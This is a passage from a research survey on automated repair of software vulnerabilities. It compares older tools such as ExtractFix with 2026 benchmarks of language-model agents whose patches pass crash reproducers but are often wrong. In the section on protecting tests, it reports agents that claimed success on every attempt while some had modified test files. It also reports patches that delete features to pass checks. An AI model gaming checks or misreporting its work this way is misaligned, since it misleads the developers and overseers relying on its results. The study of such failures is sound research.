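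The evaluation of Fix2Fit used 81 defects in six C projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each project had between 3 and 23 developer tests. After 24 hours of fuzzing, Fix2Fit had removed from 28 percent of the plausible patches for libarchive to 95 percent for libchewing. For FFmpeg it removed 61 percent, compared with 52 percent for AFL.

Of the patches that Fix2Fit kept, 96.3 percent caused no crash on any input generated by Fix2Fit or two other fuzzers, compared with 85.4 percent of those kept after filtering with AFL alone. Gao and colleagues do not count how many of the surviving patches were correct. Many wrong ones probably remained, since the patches left for an average FFmpeg defect still fell into about 99 groups that behaved differently on the tests. Gao and colleagues estimate that knowing the right output for five to ten well-chosen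 inputs would raise the overall reduction in patches to as much as 93 percent, assuming that each answer rules out all but one of the groups it separates.

### Senx and ExtractFix: enforcing a safety condition

Fuzzing discards bad patches after a tool has produced them. Another approach is to work out from the crash what condition the program violated and write a patch that enforces it. A patch based on a single crash can then protect against many other inputs.

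Huang, Lie and colleagues (2019), in *Using Safety Properties to Generate Vulnerability Patches*, did this with Senx, which handles buffer overflows, integer overflows and bad casts (treating an object in memory as the wrong type). For each class, a person writes one general rule, such as that a program must not access memory beyond the end of a buffer. Senx then works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on the crashing input and identifies the rule that the program breaks, and where.
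2. It rewrites the rule using the program's own variables and functions.
3. It looks for a place in the code where all of those variables are available.
4. It inserts a check there, which usually sends the program to existing error-handling code if the rule would be broken.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that reverses a string. The user supplies the string and its length, and the program overflows its buffer if the stated length is too short. The function that reverses the string doesn't know the size of the buffer, so the check has to go in the main function, which allocates it. Huang and colleagues argue that tools such as SemFix and Angelix could generate the wrong check. Given two tests with strings of one and two characters that should work, and two with strings of three characters that should fail, the tools would require every string to have fewer than three characters.

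Senx produced patches for 32 of 42 vulnerabilities in 11 applications, and Huang and colleagues count all 32 as correct. It produced no patch for the other ten, most often because it found no place in the code where all the variables it needed were available. Producing no patch is better than producing a wrong one, and GenProg could have avoided many of its mistakes if it had been able to do the same. But Senx handles only some classes of vulnerability, which made up 25 percent of the reports Huang and colleagues sampled from the three most common categories in 2018.

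ExtractFix, presented in *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), extends this idea to changes made some distance from the crash. It starts with a template for each kind of crash, such as that a divisor must not be zero, or that the source and destination must not overlap in a call to `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory. ExtractFix fills in the template with the program's variables and works backwards to find what must hold at an earlier point to guarantee the condition at the crash. It then constructs a small change that makes this true.

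One of their examples comes from Coreutils, a set of basic Unix tools. A function fills a buffer with a repeated pattern by copying what it has already written, doubling the length each time:

```c
for (i = 3; i < size / 2; i *= 2)
    memcpy(r + i, r, i);
if (i < size)
    memcpy(r + i, r, size - i);    /* may overlap */
```

If `size` is 13, the loop stops with `i` at 6, and the last line copies seven bytes to a destination only six bytes after the source, so the two regions overlap by one byte. ExtractFix uses this crash to derive the condition `size <= 2*i` for the last copy, then changes `i < size / 2` to `i <= size / 2`, which is the developers' fix. Fix2Fit instead produces `i < size / 2 || i == 6`, which works when `size` is 13 but leaves the same error when `size` is 7.

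Gao, Wang and colleagues compared four tools on 56 vulnerabilities. Twenty-six came from ManyBugs, with an average of about 2,900 tests per defect. They collected the other 30 from seven popular applications, with an exploit and only a few developer tests for each. They counted a patch as correct if it was equivalent to the developers' patch.

| Tool | Patched, of 56 | Correct | Correct, of 26 with many tests | Correct, of 30 with few tests |
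|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 31 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Angelix | 21 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fix2Fit | 33 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| ExtractFix | 43 | 28 | 12 | 16 |

The last column is closest to the usual situation with a new vulnerability, where the main evidence is one crashing input. ExtractFix did far better in that column than the tools that rely on tests. Fix2Fit's fuzzing helped, but two thirds of the patches it returned across the whole benchmark were wrong.

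The comparison favours ExtractFix somewhat. Its developers chose vulnerabilities of the kinds it supports, in programs that its symbolic execution engine could run, and judged the patches themselves. Each of the other three tools also failed to run on some of the applications. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 16 correct patches and four.

ExtractFix still produced 15 patches that were not equivalent to the developers'. Some were incomplete because ExtractFix had missed paths through loops when it worked backwards from the crash. Others prevented the crash but did not match what the developers intended. In CVE-2017-7601, libtiff shifts a 64-bit number left by the number of bits per sample specified in an image, which overflows at 63 or more. ExtractFix added a check that returns if the value is at least 63, while the developers' check returns if it is above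 16. Both patches prevent the overflow, but only the developers' patch returns for values from 17 to 62, and ExtractFix could not have inferred that limit from the crash.

A safety condition also does not specify what the program should do when the condition fails. In the toy function, the condition is that the comment's length plus one is at most 16. A patch that returns −1 for longer comments satisfies this condition, but so does one that returns 0 with an empty buffer. Senx solves this by calling the developers' existing error-handling code, but the toy function has none.

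### Scoring in the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, was a contest between systems that found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. The organizers wrote the vulnerable programs themselves and gave them to the systems only in compiled form. They knew that a crash check alone would invite destructive patches. As Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain, a program that does nothing has perfect security. MIT Lincoln Laboratory makes the same point in a brochure about the contest. The organizers therefore multiplied three numbers:

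$$\text{score}=\text{availability}\times\text{security}\times\text{evaluation}$$

Availability was the lower of two scores, one for function and one for performance. For function, the author of each program also wrote a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each of which checked the program's response. The score fell faster than the share of tests passed, so a patch that made the program fail half the tests lost more than half of its points. For performance, the organizers measured processor time, memory and file size. In the qualifying round, a patch that doubled the processor time or memory scored zero.

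Security depended on whether the patched program withstood attacks, and evaluation rewarded a system for demonstrating an attack on the original. The qualifying round covered 131 programs, with these possible results for each:

| Submission | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect patch and a working attack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect patch only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
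| Original program, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program that does nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The organizers multiplied the numbers, so perfect security could not make up for a useless program. David Brumley (2018), whose company's system won the final, gives the practical reason for checking that a patched program still works: "if a patch breaks your system you're not going to install it".

In the final, the seven best systems attacked each other's programs over 96 rounds. A program's security score was now 2 if nobody broke into it and 1 if someone did, so an unpatched program could still score points. Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, and the team scored nothing for it in that round. Only 20 of the 82 sets of programs were broken into, and several teams lost points by patching programs that nobody had broken into. Price and colleagues conclude that the best strategy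 would have been to wait for a successful attack before patching.

The performance score also did less than the organizers had hoped to favour patches that fixed the particular flaw over general defences that slow down the whole program. Many of the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organizers padded them with an unused PDF file and a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams could remove both without affecting any test, then use the saved time and memory for general defences.

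## What the findings predicted for crash reproducers, and what later studies found

The Cyber Grand Challenge gave no points for a secure program that had stopped working. Many later evaluations of vulnerability repair have weaker requirements. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used to evaluate repair by language models. In three of them, including the vulnerabilities from the ExtractFix paper, a patch counts as correct if one crash reproducer no longer produces a sanitizer report.

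Most new patches for such benchmarks come from agents, which are language models that can read and edit a project's files and run programs. The older results suggest which incorrect patches would pass a reproducer, and several studies, nearly all from 2026, show which ones did.

### What the older authors said

The older warnings were about tests in general rather than crash reproducers. Qi and colleagues blamed most of the implausible patches in their audit on weak proxies, which include crash reproducers. They also concluded that a tool needs information beyond a passing test suite to produce correct patches, at least with the test suites of the time.

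Weimer came closer in his 2013 keynote, when he warned about tests that pass whenever a known bad string is absent from the output. Sanitizer checks usually work this way, with a script that runs the program, searches the output for a sanitizer report, and accepts the patch if it finds none. Weimer also noted that researchers had many tools for generating test inputs but often only one way to judge the results: "if it crashes on that input, that's bad". As a next step, he proposed partial-correctness oracles, which catch some wrong behaviour without specifying everything the program should do.

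His three questions about tests have these answers for a reproducer:

| Question | Answer for a crash reproducer |
|---|---|
| Can the empty program pass it? | Yes, because it exits before anything can go wrong |
| Can an infinite loop pass it? | Yes, unless the script counts a timeout as a failure |
| Can a program that always crashes pass it? | Usually not, but it may if the script looks only for the original crash |

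The details of the script matter for the last two. The verification server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* does not count a timeout as a crash. Le and colleagues wrote their scripts to reject a patch only for a crash associated with the vulnerability, so a program that crashed for another reason might pass. This was reasonable because a program may properly exit with an error on invalid input. They also ran the project's tests.

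### Four predictions

None of the older authors made the following predictions about language models. They are inferences from the older results.

1. A reproducer on its own will accept patches that delete the vulnerable feature or exit before reaching it. Most plausible patches in the 2015 audit did something of this kind, even though they had passed tests of the program's output.
2. Regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, will catch such patches only if they use the affected feature, which the original tests for nullhttpd did not.
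3. Fuzzing the patched program will expose crashes that remain, but not features that have gone. Of the five patches for the 16-byte buffer, fuzzing ruled out the larger buffer but not the deletion.
4. A generator that tends to write what a human developer would write will produce a larger share of correct patches, even though the check is no stricter. Prophet achieved this by ranking candidates, and a language model trained on human code might have a similar preference.

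### Deletions pass, but other mistakes are now common

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in 32 C and C++ projects, giving each agent the crash reproducer and the sanitizer report. They then ran each patched program on other inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version, and ran the project's unit tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a patch passed.

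| Agent and model | Original reproducer | All crashing inputs | Every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 45.3 |

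On average, about 45 percent of the patches that stopped the reproducer failed a later check.

Some of these patches deleted code, which matches the first prediction. In nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, a copy operation overflowed a buffer. One agent deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. The reproducer stopped crashing because the faulty copy no longer ran, but the library lost an important feature. Shen and colleagues also found acceptable deletions, such as removing the second of two statements that free the same memory.

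In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) describe similar patches from their entry in the AI Cyber Challenge. During development, they noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early, and these often passed when a project had few functional tests. In the final, one incorrect patch left a fault in a JSON parser and wrapped a call to the parser in an exception handler that returned nothing if the parser failed.

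Deletion seems to be less dominant than in 2015, when it accounted for 152 of the 169 plausible but incorrect patches. Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the reproducer but failed a later check, and 41 of them added an incomplete check near the crash. The other 40 include deletions, patches that left the program producing wrong results, and checks that rejected valid inputs. Shen and colleagues do not say how many were deletions.

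These proportions partly reflect the choice of tasks, which include only vulnerabilities whose correct fix lies outside the functions that were active when the program crashed. A check near the crash is less likely to fix these vulnerabilities fully, so the overall failure rate and the share of incomplete checks are probably higher than for ordinary vulnerabilities.

An example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without deleting anything and still be wrong. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, but a wrong condition made it skip this step for certain calls. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary argument as the array and read memory out of bounds. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the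 crash that the argument was an array.

The reproducer no longer crashes mruby after this patch. But if the caller passes an array as that argument, mruby unpacks it as though it held all the arguments, and computes a wrong answer without crashing. A similar call that assigns to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still reads out of bounds, so the fix is incomplete in Yu and colleagues' terms.

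Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, measured how often fixes are incomplete in this way. They used 101 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++. Once a patch blocked the exploit it was based on, they searched for a different exploit of the same vulnerability that still worked. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, they found such an exploit in 41 of the 101 runs. With models from three other developers, the rate ranged from 31 to 47 percent.

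Iranmanesh and colleagues confirmed every exploit by running it, but they did not check automatically that each one used a different route. They therefore call 41 percent an upper bound on the rate of distinct bypasses. But the search was limited, so some of the patches for which it found no exploit may also have been incomplete.

Human fixes had the same problem. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote exploits that still worked after the official fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the intended directory. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path begins with that directory's path, but if the directory is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passes. The developers fixed this more than nine years later. A sanitizer would not have helped, because writing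 a file to the wrong place is not a memory error.

### Regression tests often missed the affected feature

The 2026 benchmark by Le and colleagues comes close to a direct test of the second prediction. It has 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go or Rust. For each bug, Le and colleagues had a reproducer, the project's existing tests, and the tests that the developers added along with their own fix. The added tests use the affected feature, while the existing ones may not. They ran the same agent with three models from Anthropic:

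| | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the reproducer | 77.7% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Passed the existing tests | 97.3% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Passed with the developers' added tests | 43.8% | 48.2% | 60.7% |
| Stopped the reproducer but failed the added tests, as a share of those that stopped it | 43.7% | 43.2% | 32.7% |

At most six of each model's 112 patches failed the existing tests. Of the patches that stopped the reproducer, between 33 and 44 percent failed the added tests. The gap between stopping the reproducer and passing the added tests was widest for C and C++, though the sample included only 25 bugs in those languages. Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the reproducer for 23 of these bugs and passed the added tests for nine.

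A php bug shows the kind of patch that only the added tests can catch. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed php because code that expected a string received something else. One possible patch raises an error there unless both arguments are strings. This stops the crash and passes all the existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which php should accept by converting the string to a number. The developers' added test catches the mistake because it makes this second call and checks the result.

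The benchmark probably overstates how often existing tests miss a bad patch. It includes only bugs for which the developers added or changed a test, which they had more reason to do if the existing tests did not cover the feature. The added tests may also reject some good patches, for example by requiring one particular response to an invalid input. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be too narrow, and they treat a pass as evidence that a patch agrees with the developers, not as proof that it is correct.

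The AI Cyber Challenge provides a comparison between vulnerabilities with and without functional tests. Kim and colleagues submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organizers accepted 31 of them after reviewing them by hand. Kim and colleagues later worked out which vulnerability each patch addressed:

| Vulnerabilities | Patches submitted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organizers, with functional tests | 28 | 1 |
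| Not planted on purpose, without such tests | 14 | 10 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the functional tests. That is plausible, but the vulnerabilities that were not deliberately planted may instead have been harder to fix. Experts designed the planted ones for the contest, while the others were either side effects of the planting or real flaws that nobody had known about. *ATLANTIS* (2025) gives the same totals of 42 and 31, but it is an earlier report on the same competition entry, so it does not provide independent support.

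Functional tests did not always work so well on the planted vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026), a retrospective study of the same competition, reports on two agents run separately under laboratory conditions. Their patches had to compile, stop the reproducer and pass the functional tests before two experts reviewed them. The experts found errors in 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46 percent).

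Kim and colleagues found only one incorrect patch among 28, which is surprising because MultiRetrieval was also one of the agents in their system. The two studies differed in their models, reviewers and selection of vulnerabilities, and neither paper explains why the results differ.

The experts found several kinds of error. Some patches suppressed the crash but left its cause in place, for instance by capping the number of iterations of an endless loop. Others fixed only one of the ways to reach a fault, introduced a new bug such as a memory leak, or reflected a misunderstanding of a network protocol. Still others changed the program's behavior in ways the functional tests did not cover. One of these was meant to stop archives from writing outside their directory, but it also rewrote the links inside every archive the program unpacked.

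These last cases fit the prediction well, because the projects had tests but they missed the behaviour that changed. A stricter study would record, for each vulnerability, whether any test runs the patched code and checks its result. Neither Kim and colleagues nor *SoK* reports this, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the difference in error rates comes from test coverage.

According to Iranmanesh and colleagues, another recent benchmark, PVBench, also shows that reproducers and functional tests together can still overestimate how often repair succeeds.

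Tests and their expected output also need protection from the patch. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* reports that Claude Code claimed success on every vulnerability it attempted. When the researchers ran the full test suites, they found three cases in which the patched program failed functional tests or the agent had modified the test files. One of GenProg's programs had earlier exploited the same weakness by deleting the file of trusted output.

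### Fuzzing found remaining crashes but few lost features

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with their own repair tool, Kumushi, on 178 bugs in 30 C and C++ projects. Both tools used GPT-5.2. When a patch stopped the reproducer and passed the project's tests, Wang and colleagues tried it on further crashing inputs from 12 hours of fuzzing. Three security researchers then judged each surviving patch without knowing which tool had produced it.

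| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the reproducer and passed the project's tests | 174 | 175 |
| Also survived the inputs from fuzzing | 153 | 152 |
| Reviewers found that it fixed the underlying defect | 119 | 129 |

Fuzzing rejected 12 or 13 percent of the patches. The reviewers then classified 34 of Codex's remaining patches (22 percent) and 23 of Kumushi's (15 percent) as "symptom fixes", which prevent or reduce the crash but leave the underlying defect in the code. Codex's most common kind of symptom fix was a guard at the site of the crash, with 13 cases.

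A symptom fix is not always incorrect in the sense used for the older tools. A guard near the crash may give acceptable behaviour on every input, even though the faulty code is elsewhere. The figures of 22 and 15 percent may therefore include some patches that work. They still show that the automatic checks missed a difference that experts could see. Codex and Kumushi had almost identical scores before the review. On the 144 bugs where both had a surviving patch, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and had no preference on the other 37.

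Wang and colleagues were looking for unrepaired defects and did not measure lost features separately. Shen and colleagues did, because they ran each patched program on harmless inputs in three ways:

| Check on normal behaviour | Average pass rate of the 11 agents |
|---|---|
| No new sanitizer report on harmless inputs | 95.7% |
| Same output as the correctly patched program | 75.5% |
| Project's unit tests | 79.9% |

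Checking for crashes on harmless inputs generated by fuzzing caught few patches, although about a quarter of the patches changed the program's output on those inputs. This is the clearest support for the third prediction. The fuzzer had often found the right inputs, but the crash check missed the changes in output.

The unit tests missed some of the same damage. Without the comparison of outputs, the agents' average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none properly fixed the vulnerability. Fifteen left the program producing wrong results, and three rejected valid inputs.

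They could make this comparison because they had a correct patch for every task, which a developer with an unfixed vulnerability lacks. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead, but that would count some correct changes as errors. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they generated tests from buggy programs.

Comparing a program's internal state can also misjudge patches. AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 repair tasks from Meta, compares the state of individual functions after a patch. Shen and colleagues object that this may reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically but differ in their intermediate steps. PATCH-SIM had wrongly rejected some developers' patches for a similar reason.

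Fuzzing also missed some unrepaired defects, though catching them is supposed to be its strength. Shen and colleagues spent 20 minutes generating inputs for each vulnerability. They later reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1 percent left the underlying defect partly unfixed.

### Language models write better patches under the same kind of check

The share of wrong patches among those that pass the initial checks has fallen a long way since 2015:

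| Patches | What they had already passed | Who or what judged them | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in the 2015 audit | tests of the program's output | new tests, reading the code | 93% |
| 11 agents, Shen and colleagues | reproducer | more inputs, output comparison, unit tests | 45% |
| Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, *SoK* | reproducer, functional tests | two experts | 38% and 46% |
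| Claude Opus 4.7, Le and colleagues | reproducer | developers' added tests | 33% |
| Codex and Kumushi, Wang and colleagues | reproducer, project's tests | fuzzing, then reviewers | 32% and 26% |

The last row counts symptom fixes as wrong. The rows use different programs and standards, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference from 2015 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The older patches had to produce correct output on every test input, and 93 percent were still wrong. In two of the newer sets, from Shen and colleagues and from Le and colleagues, patches had to pass only a reproducer, and more than half in each set also passed the stricter checks.

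Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the checks stay the same and only the model changes. In PatchBench, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenHands agent raised the share of tasks that passed every check from 42.3 to 58.2 percent. The pass rate on the reproducer rose only from 96.2 to 98.1 percent, so a benchmark that used the reproducer alone would have shown almost none of this improvement.

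In a similar comparison by Iranmanesh and colleagues, two reviewers examined patches that had passed the same automatic checks, without knowing which model had written each one. They looked for unwanted changes to the program, weakened security code and interference with tests. They rejected one of 99 completed patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 from GPT-5.6-luna. How reliably a pass indicated an acceptable patch therefore depended heavily on which model wrote it, as the earlier calculation about selection implies.

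An agent can also pass the reproducer more often without producing much better patches. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs in their benchmark, once with only a description of each bug and once with the reproducer's source code as well. With the source code, its patches stopped the reproducer from triggering the bug in 59 cases instead of 43, but they passed the developers' added tests, which the model could not see, in 30 cases instead of 26.

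The results are consistent with the fourth prediction but do not establish that a preference for human-like patches is the reason, because language models have other advantages over GenProg. They can write expressions that appear nowhere in the program, and can use comments, bug reports and sanitizer reports to work out what the code is for. The actual fix may also have been in their training data.

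Shen and colleagues investigated that last possibility on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 public vulnerabilities. About 25 percent of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own. This similarity is weak evidence of memory, since there are only a few ways to write a missing bounds check. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. The share of near-copies fell almost to zero, but the agents still solved 45 percent of the tasks on average, so memory cannot explain all of their success. How much memory helps on public vulnerabilities is unknown, because the PatchBench tasks are also harder in other ways.

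None of these comparisons includes a tool like Kali, which can only delete code. Running such a tool on the same vulnerabilities, with the same reproducers and regression tests, would show how often deleting code is enough to pass. It would also help separate the quality of the models from the weakness of the checks, because a model's passing patch is poor evidence that it understood the defect if a deletion passes too.
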